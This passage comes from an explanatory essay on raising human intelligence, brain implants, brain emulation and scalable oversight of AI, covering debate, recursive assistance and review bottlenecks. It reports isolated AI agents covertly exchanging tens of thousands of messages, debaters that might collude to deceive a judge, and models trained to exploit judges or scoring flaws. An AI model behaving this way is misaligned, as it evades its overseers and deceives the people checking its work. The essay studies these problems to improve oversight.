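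*Iterated embryo selection* would be selective breeding of humans in a laboratory. Technicians would choose the best embryo, grow stem cells from it, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine them with eggs and sperm from other selected embryos. They would then repeat the process. Each cycle might take months, compared with decades for a human generation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each cycle would add at most 65 IQ points after five cycles and at most 130 after ten.

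The unsolved step is making healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. In 2016 a Japanese team produced live mice from eggs grown entirely in the laboratory, but human cells have proved harder. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that determine which genes are active in the embryo, and lab-grown cells often have the wrong ones. Benson-Tilsen calls this problem the main bottleneck for every strong genetic method, because a cell with an ideal genome is useless if it cannot develop into a healthy child.

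*Germline editing* would change the DNA directly, usually with CRISPR, a tool that cuts it at a chosen place. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited a single gene in two baby girls to make them resistant to HIV. He achieved only part of the intended change, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Raising intelligence substantially would take hundreds of edits, each of which risks damaging the DNA somewhere else. Scientists would also have to know which variants *cause* higher ability. Parents pass on long stretches of DNA together, so a score can work well using markers that only lie near the causes, but changing one of those markers alone would do nothing.

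Benson-Tilsen guesses that germline methods could add more than 50 IQ points. He starts from a genetic score that predicts 12% of the variance in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is √0.12, or a little over one-third. If technicians could raise the score by ten standard deviations, IQ should rise by about a third of that, or 3.3 standard deviations (about 50 points). He estimates very roughly that one way of doing this would cost $100,000 and take a few months once the cell biology worked. He labels the summary table in the same overview "made-up numbers". The calculation assumes that a relationship measured among ordinary people holds for scores no one has ever had. Even if he is right, 50 points is less than half the distance from an average person to his target of 205.

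Editing adult brains would avoid the wait for a child to grow up by putting helpful gene variants into volunteers' brain cells. The main unsolved problem is delivering the edits, because the brain has billions of cells behind a barrier that keeps most large molecules out. Many of the relevant genes also have their effects before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which is again a guess. No one has shown any gain in intelligence in a healthy person.

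### Would it be ready in time?

Genetic methods would struggle to pass the timing test, because the children have to grow up first. The dates below count from late 2026 and assume that a researcher starts work at 25:

| Method | Likely effect | What has to happen first | When it could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants and training | 0 to 3 points, often temporary | Nothing | Now |
| Embryo selection | About 3 to 5 points | A child grows up | About 2053 |
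| Iterated selection or germline editing | More than 50 points (Benson-Tilsen's guess) | Researchers solve the cell biology, then a child grows up | 2057 to 2062, if the research takes 5 to 10 years |
| Adult brain editing | At most 30 to 45 points (Benson-Tilsen's guess) | Researchers solve delivery and show that it works | Unknown |

The methods available now raise intelligence too little, and those that might raise it enough arrive after 2050, the experts' median date for AGI. In a 2026 *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic methods to help, Benson-Tilsen writes that these methods are "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. But he doubts that anyone should be confident it will come that soon. He argues that current AI owes most of its ability to imitating what people have written, and still lags far behind people at forming new concepts.

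In his other reply, he supposes that each year brings a 5% chance of AGI if it has not already arrived. The chance that it has not arrived is then about 13% after 40 years (0.95⁴⁰) and about 8% after 50 (0.95⁵⁰). If augmentation would otherwise save the world in 50 years, achieving it ten years sooner would cut the risk by about five percentage points. If the yearly chance of AGI were 10%, the reduction would be about one point.

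This is a good argument for spending some money on augmentation, since even one percentage point off the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. But relying on augmentation would be unwise, because the same calculation gives an 87% chance that AGI arrives before the 40 years are up, or more than 98% if the annual chance of AGI is 10%. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is a top priority, and asks what people would do with one. He points out that getting augmentation a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. Either change shifts the comparison in the timing test by one year.

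Benson-Tilsen expects methods that work on adults to take decades too. Geneticists can learn which variants matter from billions of people already alive, but nobody has comparable data on ways to change an adult brain. Scientists would have to try one method after another, waiting months or years for each result. Volunteers would also get better at intelligence tests through practice, which would make real gains hard to detect. He says he would probably drop his own work to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but no such programme exists.

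Much smaller sums are available. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, opened a $2–4 million grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" and planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November. Benson-Tilsen agreed to be a reviewer. A comment on one of his posts suggested that strong germline methods might be technically feasible within five or ten years for roughly $200 million to $1 billion. The round's maximum of $4 million is 2% of the lower estimate. The fund also describes intelligence enhancement as a way for humans to "keep pace with AI". That is a more ambitious aim than producing people who can solve alignment, and biological methods are much less likely to achieve it.

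### Would smarter humans lower the risk?

Smarter people could build dangerous AI as well as prevent it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would still reduce existential risk (X-risk) from AI overall, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. His main argument is that good outcomes take more ideas to achieve than bad ones. Operating on a patient, for example, takes more knowledge than cutting one open. If people get only one chance to build a safe superintelligence, they cannot learn by trial and error, so they need unusual foresight. He adds that a world with millions more geniuses would have less reason to gamble on AGI to cure diseases, and that abler AI researchers would find it harder to ignore the danger of their work.

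He also applies the *reversal test*, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to expose bias towards the status quo. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be ideal by coincidence, then making people more intelligent would probably help. The first premise is questionable, because a less intelligent humanity would probably take longer to build AGI, which might give its institutions more time to prepare.

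In January 2026 Benson-Tilsen collected the arguments against raising human intelligence in *HIA and X-risk part 2: Why it hurts*. He does not believe all of them, but says some give him pause. The most important is that extra intelligence would speed up AI research more than it would speed up regulation. New ideas can transform a research field within months, whereas a treaty also requires persuasion, negotiation and time for people to change their minds. Companies could offer gifted young people money and status, and alignment research would have trouble competing for them. Alignment research also benefits less from extra people, because researchers cannot yet experiment on the systems that worry them most, and often have to solve one problem before they can start on the next.

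This argument is a problem even for a plan that halts AI first. Inspectors can look for the huge data centres that train leading models, but theoretical research needs only ordinary computers and conversation. Benson-Tilsen thinks augmented people would speed up theoretical research most. During a halt lasting decades, they might find ways to build dangerous AI with much less hardware, which would make the halt harder to enforce.

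High intelligence does not guarantee good judgement either. One commenter on the January post observed that millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none work on the risks of AI. Linus Pauling won two Nobel prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which later trials did not support. Hinton and LeCun shared the highest award in computer science but disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people far more intelligent than these would make fewer such mistakes, but that is speculation because no one has met such a person.

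The effect on risk therefore depends partly on who becomes more intelligent and what they work on. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a carefully chosen group of visibly altruistic people, enhanced slowly and working in a well-designed institution. They accept that others might reasonably fear a grab for power. Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use the technology, because he thinks restricting it would be unfair and impractical. Open access makes it less likely that a small group will dominate everyone else, but it gives up control over how people use their abilities. Many of the enhanced people would probably join AI companies if those companies were still racing.

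Other objections don't depend on the effect on AI. An embryo cannot consent to genetic changes. Parents already make many decisions for children who cannot consent, including who the other parent will be, but a child created to solve alignment might face unusual pressure to work on it. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges the problem and replies that parents could also choose variants for good physical and mental health.

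Access would probably be unequal at first, since IVF is expensive and the scores work best for people of European ancestry. Some critics object to the whole project because of its association with eugenics. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had judged to be of low intelligence. Parents' choices differ from state orders, but governments that wanted more talented citizens might pressure parents. One critic commenting on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* wants any such technology to be open to everyone and combined with efforts to increase empathy.

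Editing genes safely would also take longer. An editing error could harm a child for life and pass to that child's own children, and some problems might appear only in middle age. A cautious approach would start with small changes and wait for those children to reach adulthood before trying larger ones. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* who reasoned this way guessed that even a gain of 20 to 30 IQ points would take about 50 years, until around 2076.

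## Could brain implants or brain emulation let humans keep pace?

Brain implants could avoid the wait for children to grow up, because surgeons can put them into adults. A *brain-computer interface* carries signals between the brain and a computer, in one or both directions. *Whole brain emulation* would run a detailed model of a particular person's brain on a computer. Implants already help paralysed people, but emulation has barely begun, even for worms and flies.

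### How an implant reads the brain

The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded. It has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. It works in four steps:

1. A surgeon opens the skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.
2. The electrodes pick up spikes from nearby neurons, and the implant sends this activity to a computer by radio.
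3. The user tries to move a hand towards targets on a screen, while software records which neurons fire during each attempt. This step is called calibration.
4. A program called a decoder uses those recordings to turn new activity into movements of a cursor.

A simple decoder is a weighted sum:

cursor velocity = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is how far a neuron's firing rate is above or below its average, and w is the direction and strength of the movement that has accompanied its firing. If a neuron fires faster when the user tries to move right, its faster firing moves the cursor to the right. Single neurons are unreliable, so recording with more electrodes makes the cursor steadier. Newer decoders use neural networks, but they also mostly detect intended movements, which are a small part of what a person thinks.

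A brain implant's decoder loses accuracy as electrodes shift and the recorded activity changes. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that Neuralink's participants spent about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. The company then trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of their brain activity, which cut calibration for some participants from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

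Electrodes also fail. After some of the electrode threads pulled out of the first Neuralink patient's brain, his best daily data rate fell from 8 bits a second to 2 before recovering (Neuralink, 2024). In the second patient, only 39% of the electrodes worked (Popular Science, *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*). Neuralink says later changes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 people.

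On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration would let it begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant, the kind of study companies use to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the agency has not approved the implant. More than 30 people had received one by then, up from 21 in January. The trial is open to people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the disease that Hawking had.

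### Ten bits a second again

Researchers usually measure cursor control by asking people to select squares on a grid. If the grid has N squares, the data rate is:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection counts for about 9.8 bits, so ten bits a second means choosing roughly one correct square every second.

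Able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse, and several participants with implants had reached that range by January 2026, according to Neuralink figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). This is a remarkable gain for someone who cannot move their hands, but it offers little extra speed to people who can already use a mouse.

In October Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 bits a second, which it said was better than most able-bodied people could do. The company published the figure itself, and it is one participant's best result, so a fair comparison would be with the best scores of practised mouse users. A Stanford trial reached 3.7 bits a second in 2017. If the two tests are roughly comparable, the best rate has tripled in nine years.

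Speech implants record from brain areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. Several times a second, software estimates which of the about 40 sounds of English the person is trying to make, and a language model then picks the most likely words. Some of the speed comes from the language model, much as some of Hawking's came from his predictive software.

Three peer-reviewed studies set the standard for decoding speech with brain implants. In *Nature* in 2023, Willett and colleagues decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and Metzger and colleagues did the same for a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke, using about 1,000 words. In 2024, Card and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on a man with ALS whose system stayed accurate through months of everyday conversation. Neuralink announced its own result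 in October 2026, and *«Телепатия»* (2026) reports that one participant reached 75 words a minute within a week, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

The table converts these speeds to bits at five bits a word, following Zheng and Meister's method for a typist, and subtracts nothing for errors.

| Result | Words a minute | Words wrong | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | 62 | 23.8% | 5.2 |
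| Metzger and colleagues | 78 | 25% | 6.5 |
| Card and colleagues | 32 | 2.5% | 2.7 |
| Neuralink's participant | 75 | 5.8% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary English conversation | About 150 | – | 12.5 |

All four implants were slower than conversation. Their rates are not strictly comparable with the cursor record, because the grid's targets are random and English is predictable.

### The case for merging with machines

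Musk wants Neuralink to do more than treat paralysis. In 2020 he described its mission as "If you can't beat em, join em". He argues that people think faster than they can type or speak, so a faster link would let them work with AI almost as if it were part of their own minds. In 2023 he said his long-term goal was to raise the data rate between people and machines by a factor of 1,000 or more, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023). In October 2026 he promised that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", as El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports.

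Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He expected conflict between any two species that want the same things, and thought a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". In January 2026 he and several co-founders launched Merge Labs, which aims to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of implanted electrodes. OpenAI is one of its investors.

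The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the most ambitious version in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He predicts that microscopic robots will connect the brain's outer layer to computers in the 2030s, and that this will multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. If any of these plans worked, people would be part of a superintelligence and would not have to control a separate one.

### Where the bottleneck lies

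A faster link helps only if the brain has more to send. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's implant would let him communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. Lee Miller, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University who works on brain interfaces, told MIT Technology Review that it was "folly" to expect two people joined by wires to communicate better than they could by speaking.

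Better hardware has already shown that the device need not limit the speed of communication. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims a rate of more than 200 bits a second for the company's implant, based on a test of how well the implant could identify tones that researchers played to sheep. The sheep's brains responded to each tone without the animals having to choose anything, so the result shows how much information the device can carry but is little evidence of how fast a person could give it instructions.

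The strongest argument for a faster link between brain and computer is that some things are hard to put into words. A robbery victim may picture the attacker's face clearly but need many minutes to describe it to a police artist. An implant that could read the mental picture directly would save most of that time. It would be a real advance in communication, but it would not make the victim better at reasoning about who the attacker was.

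Implants might also send signals into the brain, so that the computer could supply ideas as well as receive commands, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that this would work. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he writes that programmers do not know how to transform information into a form that a brain could use. A chip could supply the answer to a sum, but a phone can already do that. To help a mathematician find a proof, the chip would have to produce activity that her other neurons could use as part of a thought, and nobody knows what that activity would look like.

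Even if these problems were solved, the brain would still be the slow part of the combined system. If a tenth of the work has to pass through the brain at its present speed, the whole system can never run more than ten times faster, however good the computer becomes. A rival that left the brain out would have no such limit, so competition would push people to route less and less of their thinking through the brain. Kurzweil himself, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, grants that the biological share of a merged mind would eventually become trivial.

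Neuralink is already testing a small version of this division of labour. A user thinks "Hey Neuralink", and Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, carries out the task. The person still decides what to ask for, but the machine does the work and the person must check it, just as with a spoken request. If the machine part eventually made nearly all the decisions, it would mainly determine whether the merged mind still wanted what its owner wanted. Merging would therefore need alignment to succeed first, although supporters often present merging as an alternative to alignment.

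### Connecting brain tissue to brain tissue

Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about using electronics to join brain tissue to other brain tissue. Neurons already know how to make use of signals from other neurons, so engineers would not have to work out what the signals mean. He proposes two main forms:

- *Linking regions of one brain.* About half of the human brain is white matter, the wiring that carries signals over long distances, compared with about a tenth in rodents. This suggests that long-range communication matters for intelligence. Electronic links would be faster than nerve fibres and take up less space.
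- *Linking two brains.* Two people might share ideas that neither could easily put into words. This may need about a hundred times fewer connections, although Benson-Tilsen is not sure that it would make them much better at solving hard problems.

He estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while more than a million would probably be needed to have a major effect on one person's problem-solving. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which may be tolerable with a thousand electrodes but not with a million. Nor do they reproduce the two-way signalling at natural synapses, which the brain may need to learn how to use a new connection.

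The time needed to reach a million connections depends on whether one believes past trends or company plans. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that since 2008 electrode recordings have grown from a few hundred neurons at once to several thousand, or about tenfold in 17 years. At that pace, going from 1,000 connections to a million would take about 50 years. Neuralink's 2025 plans called for more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028. If the company managed that and then multiplied the number by 2.5 every year, it would reach a million in about 2032. Researchers would still have to find out whether the added connections made anyone more intelligent.

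### How whole brain emulation would work

Emulation would remove the biological bottleneck altogether. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that she never wrote down, it would probably make something up. An emulation would reproduce the processes inside her brain and so would have the memory itself, or be able to report that it had none. Building one takes three steps:

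1. *Recording activity.* Researchers measure how neurons in a living brain respond to one another, using electrodes or dyes that glow when a neuron is active.
2. *Mapping the wiring.* After death, technicians preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map is called a *connectome*.
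3. *Building the model.* Programmers give each neuron a set of equations, connect the neurons according to the map, and adjust the unknown values until the model behaves like the recordings. They then link it to a real or simulated body.

The simplest model neuron adds its inputs to a running total that decays over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models track the flow of charged particles through the cell's surface. Nobody knows how much of this detail a brain emulation needs.

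Zanichelli and colleagues summarise how far researchers have got with each animal:

| Species | Neurons | Recording and wiring | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Activity of about half the neurons, and about ten wiring maps | Reproduce basic behaviour in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete wiring maps of the adult brain | Predict how circuits respond during feeding and grooming |
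| Mouse | About 70 million | The largest dense wiring map covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Detailed circuits from parts of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | The largest map covers about 0.00007% of the brain | Human-sized networks of simplified neurons, as tests of the hardware |

Biologists published the first connectome of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but no one has yet emulated the worm faithfully. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change with experience.

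Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish. Mapping a human brain for $50 billion would require a cost of about 58 cents per neuron.

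The images would also fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, or at least a billion one-terabyte drives. Running the model would need far less storage, about one to three million gigabytes of memory, but it would take about 10¹⁹ calculations a second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The largest AI data centres already have computing power on this scale. The main obstacle is limited knowledge of the brain, especially of how it learns. Benson-Tilsen points out that scientists understand what neurons do within a second much better than the slower changes that sustained thinking depends on. A model without those changes might respond normally for a few seconds or minutes but could not form new memories.

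### What emulated people could and could not do

Supporters hope that emulation would combine human judgement with the advantages of software. Many copies of a trusted researcher could work at once, each on a different problem. A developer could pause a copy, inspect any neuron and repeat an experiment from the same starting point. Like genetically enhanced people, emulations would begin with human values. If they ran much faster than real time, they might keep up with machines.

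A 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety casts doubt on both the speed and the number of copies. It estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of every synapse in memory. The chips have to update the brain in steps of 100 microseconds and wait for one another after each step. Updating the neurons alone would take about 11 microseconds per step. The chips would have 20 microseconds for each step at five times normal speed, but only 10 at ten times normal speed. Emulations could therefore think several times faster than people but not thousands of times faster, unless someone found a much simpler model that worked as well.

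At $2 per chip per hour, each emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. Even if it ran at five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a well-paid professional. One per cent of the AI chips forecast in the memo for the end of 2027 could run about 50 emulations. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. These figures are rough, but emulations would have to be hundreds of times cheaper to compete with AI on ordinary work.

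The hope for trusted human judgement also depends on the copy being accurate. Benson-Tilsen worries most about the structures beneath the cortex, which strongly influence what people want and are harder to model than the cortex because they are more varied. Developers might fill gaps in the model with whatever made the emulation work, and produce a capable mind whose values had changed. Drugs and lack of sleep alter how people feel and learn through fairly small chemical changes, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might grow less like the original person over time, even if it seemed normal at first.

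A perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy. No one has ever woken up as software, with thousands of duplicates and the ability to rewrite their own mind, so we don't know how it would change them. Whoever owned the computers would also have great power over the emulations and, by using them, over other people. Because mapping a brain destroys it, the first volunteers would have to die in the process or already be dead.

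The greatest danger of brain emulation may be that scientists learn enough from brains to build a powerful new kind of AI before they can copy anyone faithfully. Unlike a brain with an implant, such an AI could grow as large as its hardware allowed. Benson-Tilsen counts this risk among the main reasons to prefer genetic methods, which start with a normal human brain and keep it inside a skull.

### Would either be ready in time?

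Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. One of those colleagues, Maximilian Schons, has guessed that the first convincing emulation of a mouse could come in the 2030s and of a human by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He called these dates optimistic and said the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years beyond that.

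The table applies the timing test to these dates and to the two estimates for a million-connection implant. It uses 2048 as Schons's date and two forecasts discussed earlier: Lifland's median of mid-2030 for an automated coder and the expert panel's median of 2050 for AGI.

| Technology | Possible date | Delay needed if the deadline is mid-2030 | Delay needed if the deadline is 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
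| Million-connection implant, at the pace Neuralink planned | About 2032 | About 2 years | None |
| Million-connection implant, at the pace since 2008 | About 2077 | About 47 years | About 27 years |
| Human emulation, Schons's optimistic guess | About 2048 | About 18 years | None |
| Human emulation, with his margin of error | 2068 to 2098 | 38 to 68 years | 18 to 48 years |

The two cases that need no delay are weaker than they look. With a million connections, researchers would only be starting to look for a useful way to connect brains. The first emulation might be a generic human brain that could not learn, rather than a copy of someone whose judgement people trusted.

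AI could shorten the work, but the 2026 memo estimates that even if AGI took over the research with about $10 billion to spend, a human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and a careful team would emulate a mouse successfully before it destroyed a human brain. Emulation would therefore arrive after AGI, and would be in time only if people could keep control of AGI, or halt its development, for about a year.

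The memo concludes that emulation could matter mainly during a worldwide halt to AI development. It gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and a 10% chance that countries would then agree to a halt, which makes a 1% chance of both. The author offers these numbers as crude guesses. The genetic plans also require a long halt, and someone who thinks one is likely would put the second number much higher. Even so, the memo estimates that spending an extra $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, because most of the remaining work would have to wait for better AI or for cells to grow.

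## Can humans use AI to align and check stronger AI?

Augmentation, implants and emulation are all meant to close the gap in ability between people and machines. Alignment would make the gap matter less, because people would not need to keep up with a system that has the goals its makers intend. If people are unsure what its goals are, weaker AI systems that they trust might help them check its work, which is the idea behind *scalable oversight*.

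Developers commonly align models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*:

1. People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one.
2. A second model learns to predict which answers people prefer.
3. Developers train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Training on human feedback teaches a model to produce answers that people approve of. Those are the right answers only while people can tell good work from bad. Someone who cannot follow a 50-page proof may reward one that merely looks convincing. Scalable oversight aims to give people enough help to keep judging correctly as the work gets harder.

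### The review problem

Even an honest machine can produce more than people have time to check. During a July 2026 incident, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the figure from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Reading them all at one minute each would take one person about 146 eight-hour days. A team of 146 could finish in a day, but each reader would see less than 1% of the exchange and could easily miss a plan spread across many messages.

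Software companies already face a milder form of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By April 2026, total output had tripled but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check on average.

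| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers would not reverse a change with a well-hidden flaw until someone found the flaw. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on its use, so other firms may have changed less.

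Public software projects show a similar trend, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. For people who run fleets of coding agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes that people had written with AI closed without explicit review.

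Careful review of AI work may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from their first human review to approval. Companies are handing review to AI because they have run out of reviewers, although no one has yet shown that AI reviewers would catch the errors that matter most.

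### Do people improve on the machine alone?

Chess offers the longest record of people and machines working together. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could both consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player. Human help stopped being an advantage once chess programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was more likely to make the move worse than better. Correspondence chess usually allows players to use programs, and nearly all games at its highest level now end in draws.

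Other tasks show much the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations tended to do worse than the better of the two at making decisions, and better at creating something. They also did worse when the AI alone was better than the person alone, which is the situation that matters for superintelligence.

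Newer evidence supports this. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, those who could not scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents alignment research problems. Thirty runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, although the agents in all 60 runs first read published work by human researchers.

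Keeping a person on the team can still be worthwhile because that person can stop the work. But if human intervention usually makes the results worse, competing companies have a reason to remove it. People might contribute more in a narrower role, settling specific disputes between machines instead of trying to improve the machines' work.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, because the honest side needs to find only one flaw.

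Suppose an AI adds up 1,024 invoices and a second AI disputes the total. The first AI must give a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong and the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be wrong, and the second AI challenges that one. Each round halves the number of invoices in dispute. After ten rounds only one is left, and a person can check it.

The first debate experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a simple image classifier as the judge. When the classifier saw six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When two programs took turns revealing pixels, one to support the true digit and one to support a false one, it identified 88.9%. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tried debate with language models, which argued about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 60% accurate without it. But *Debate Helps Weak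 Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate helps less when judges can read the passage themselves. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving judges evidence they lacked, and that part does not show that debate helps them follow difficult reasoning.

Elasky and Nakasako's team tested this harder case on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One model answered and defended its answer, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.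 Further rounds of debate brought no measurable improvement, so a single independent critique may be enough.

People may make better judges than weak AI does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 judgments by people on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could have been chance.

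The human result is encouraging but modest. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and more than four in ten judges were still wrong after the debate. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was not statistically significant. Groups of people did better, reaching 65.3% accuracy when their votes were weighted. When groups of similar AI judges discussed the answer, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, so adding more judges of the same kind may not help.

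Debate can also fail when a false argument contains a flaw that neither side can find, or when the two debaters cooperate to deceive the judge. Models trained through debate can learn what persuades the judge instead of what is true. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge this way and another in which debate training made models less likely to exploit flaws in how developers scored them.

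### Recursive assistance

A debate narrows a dispute until a person can settle it. *Recursive assistance* divides the whole task into manageable pieces from the start. In one version, called iterated amplification, the process works like this:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives each to a copy of an AI assistant.
2. The person combines the answers.
3. Developers train a new assistant to give the combined answer directly.
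4. The person uses the new assistant to tackle harder questions.

Another version, recursive reward modelling, uses the assistants to help a person evaluate a stronger system, which then learns from those evaluations.

Christiano and two colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on simple algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network. In 2021, OpenAI researchers tried a more natural task, summarising books. Their model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries until it had one summary of the whole book, so its trainers could check each step without reading everything. Its summaries matched the quality of an average human summary for only about 5% of books.

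More recent work has focused on criticism written by AI. According to Elasky and colleagues, it has helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the AI critics sometimes invent problems. Elasky and colleagues also cite evidence that larger models are better critics but give answers that are harder to criticise. Checking will get easier as models grow only if their criticism improves faster than their answers become harder to criticise.

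Dividing a task works well if each part has a clear answer and the parts fit together simply, as with the invoices. Many questions about AI safety are not like that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the aims of a more advanced one. Experts may disagree about this no matter how narrow the question is. Bowkis and Buhl work at the UK's AI Security Institute with their co-author Irving, one of the inventors of debate.

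### Learning from a weaker teacher

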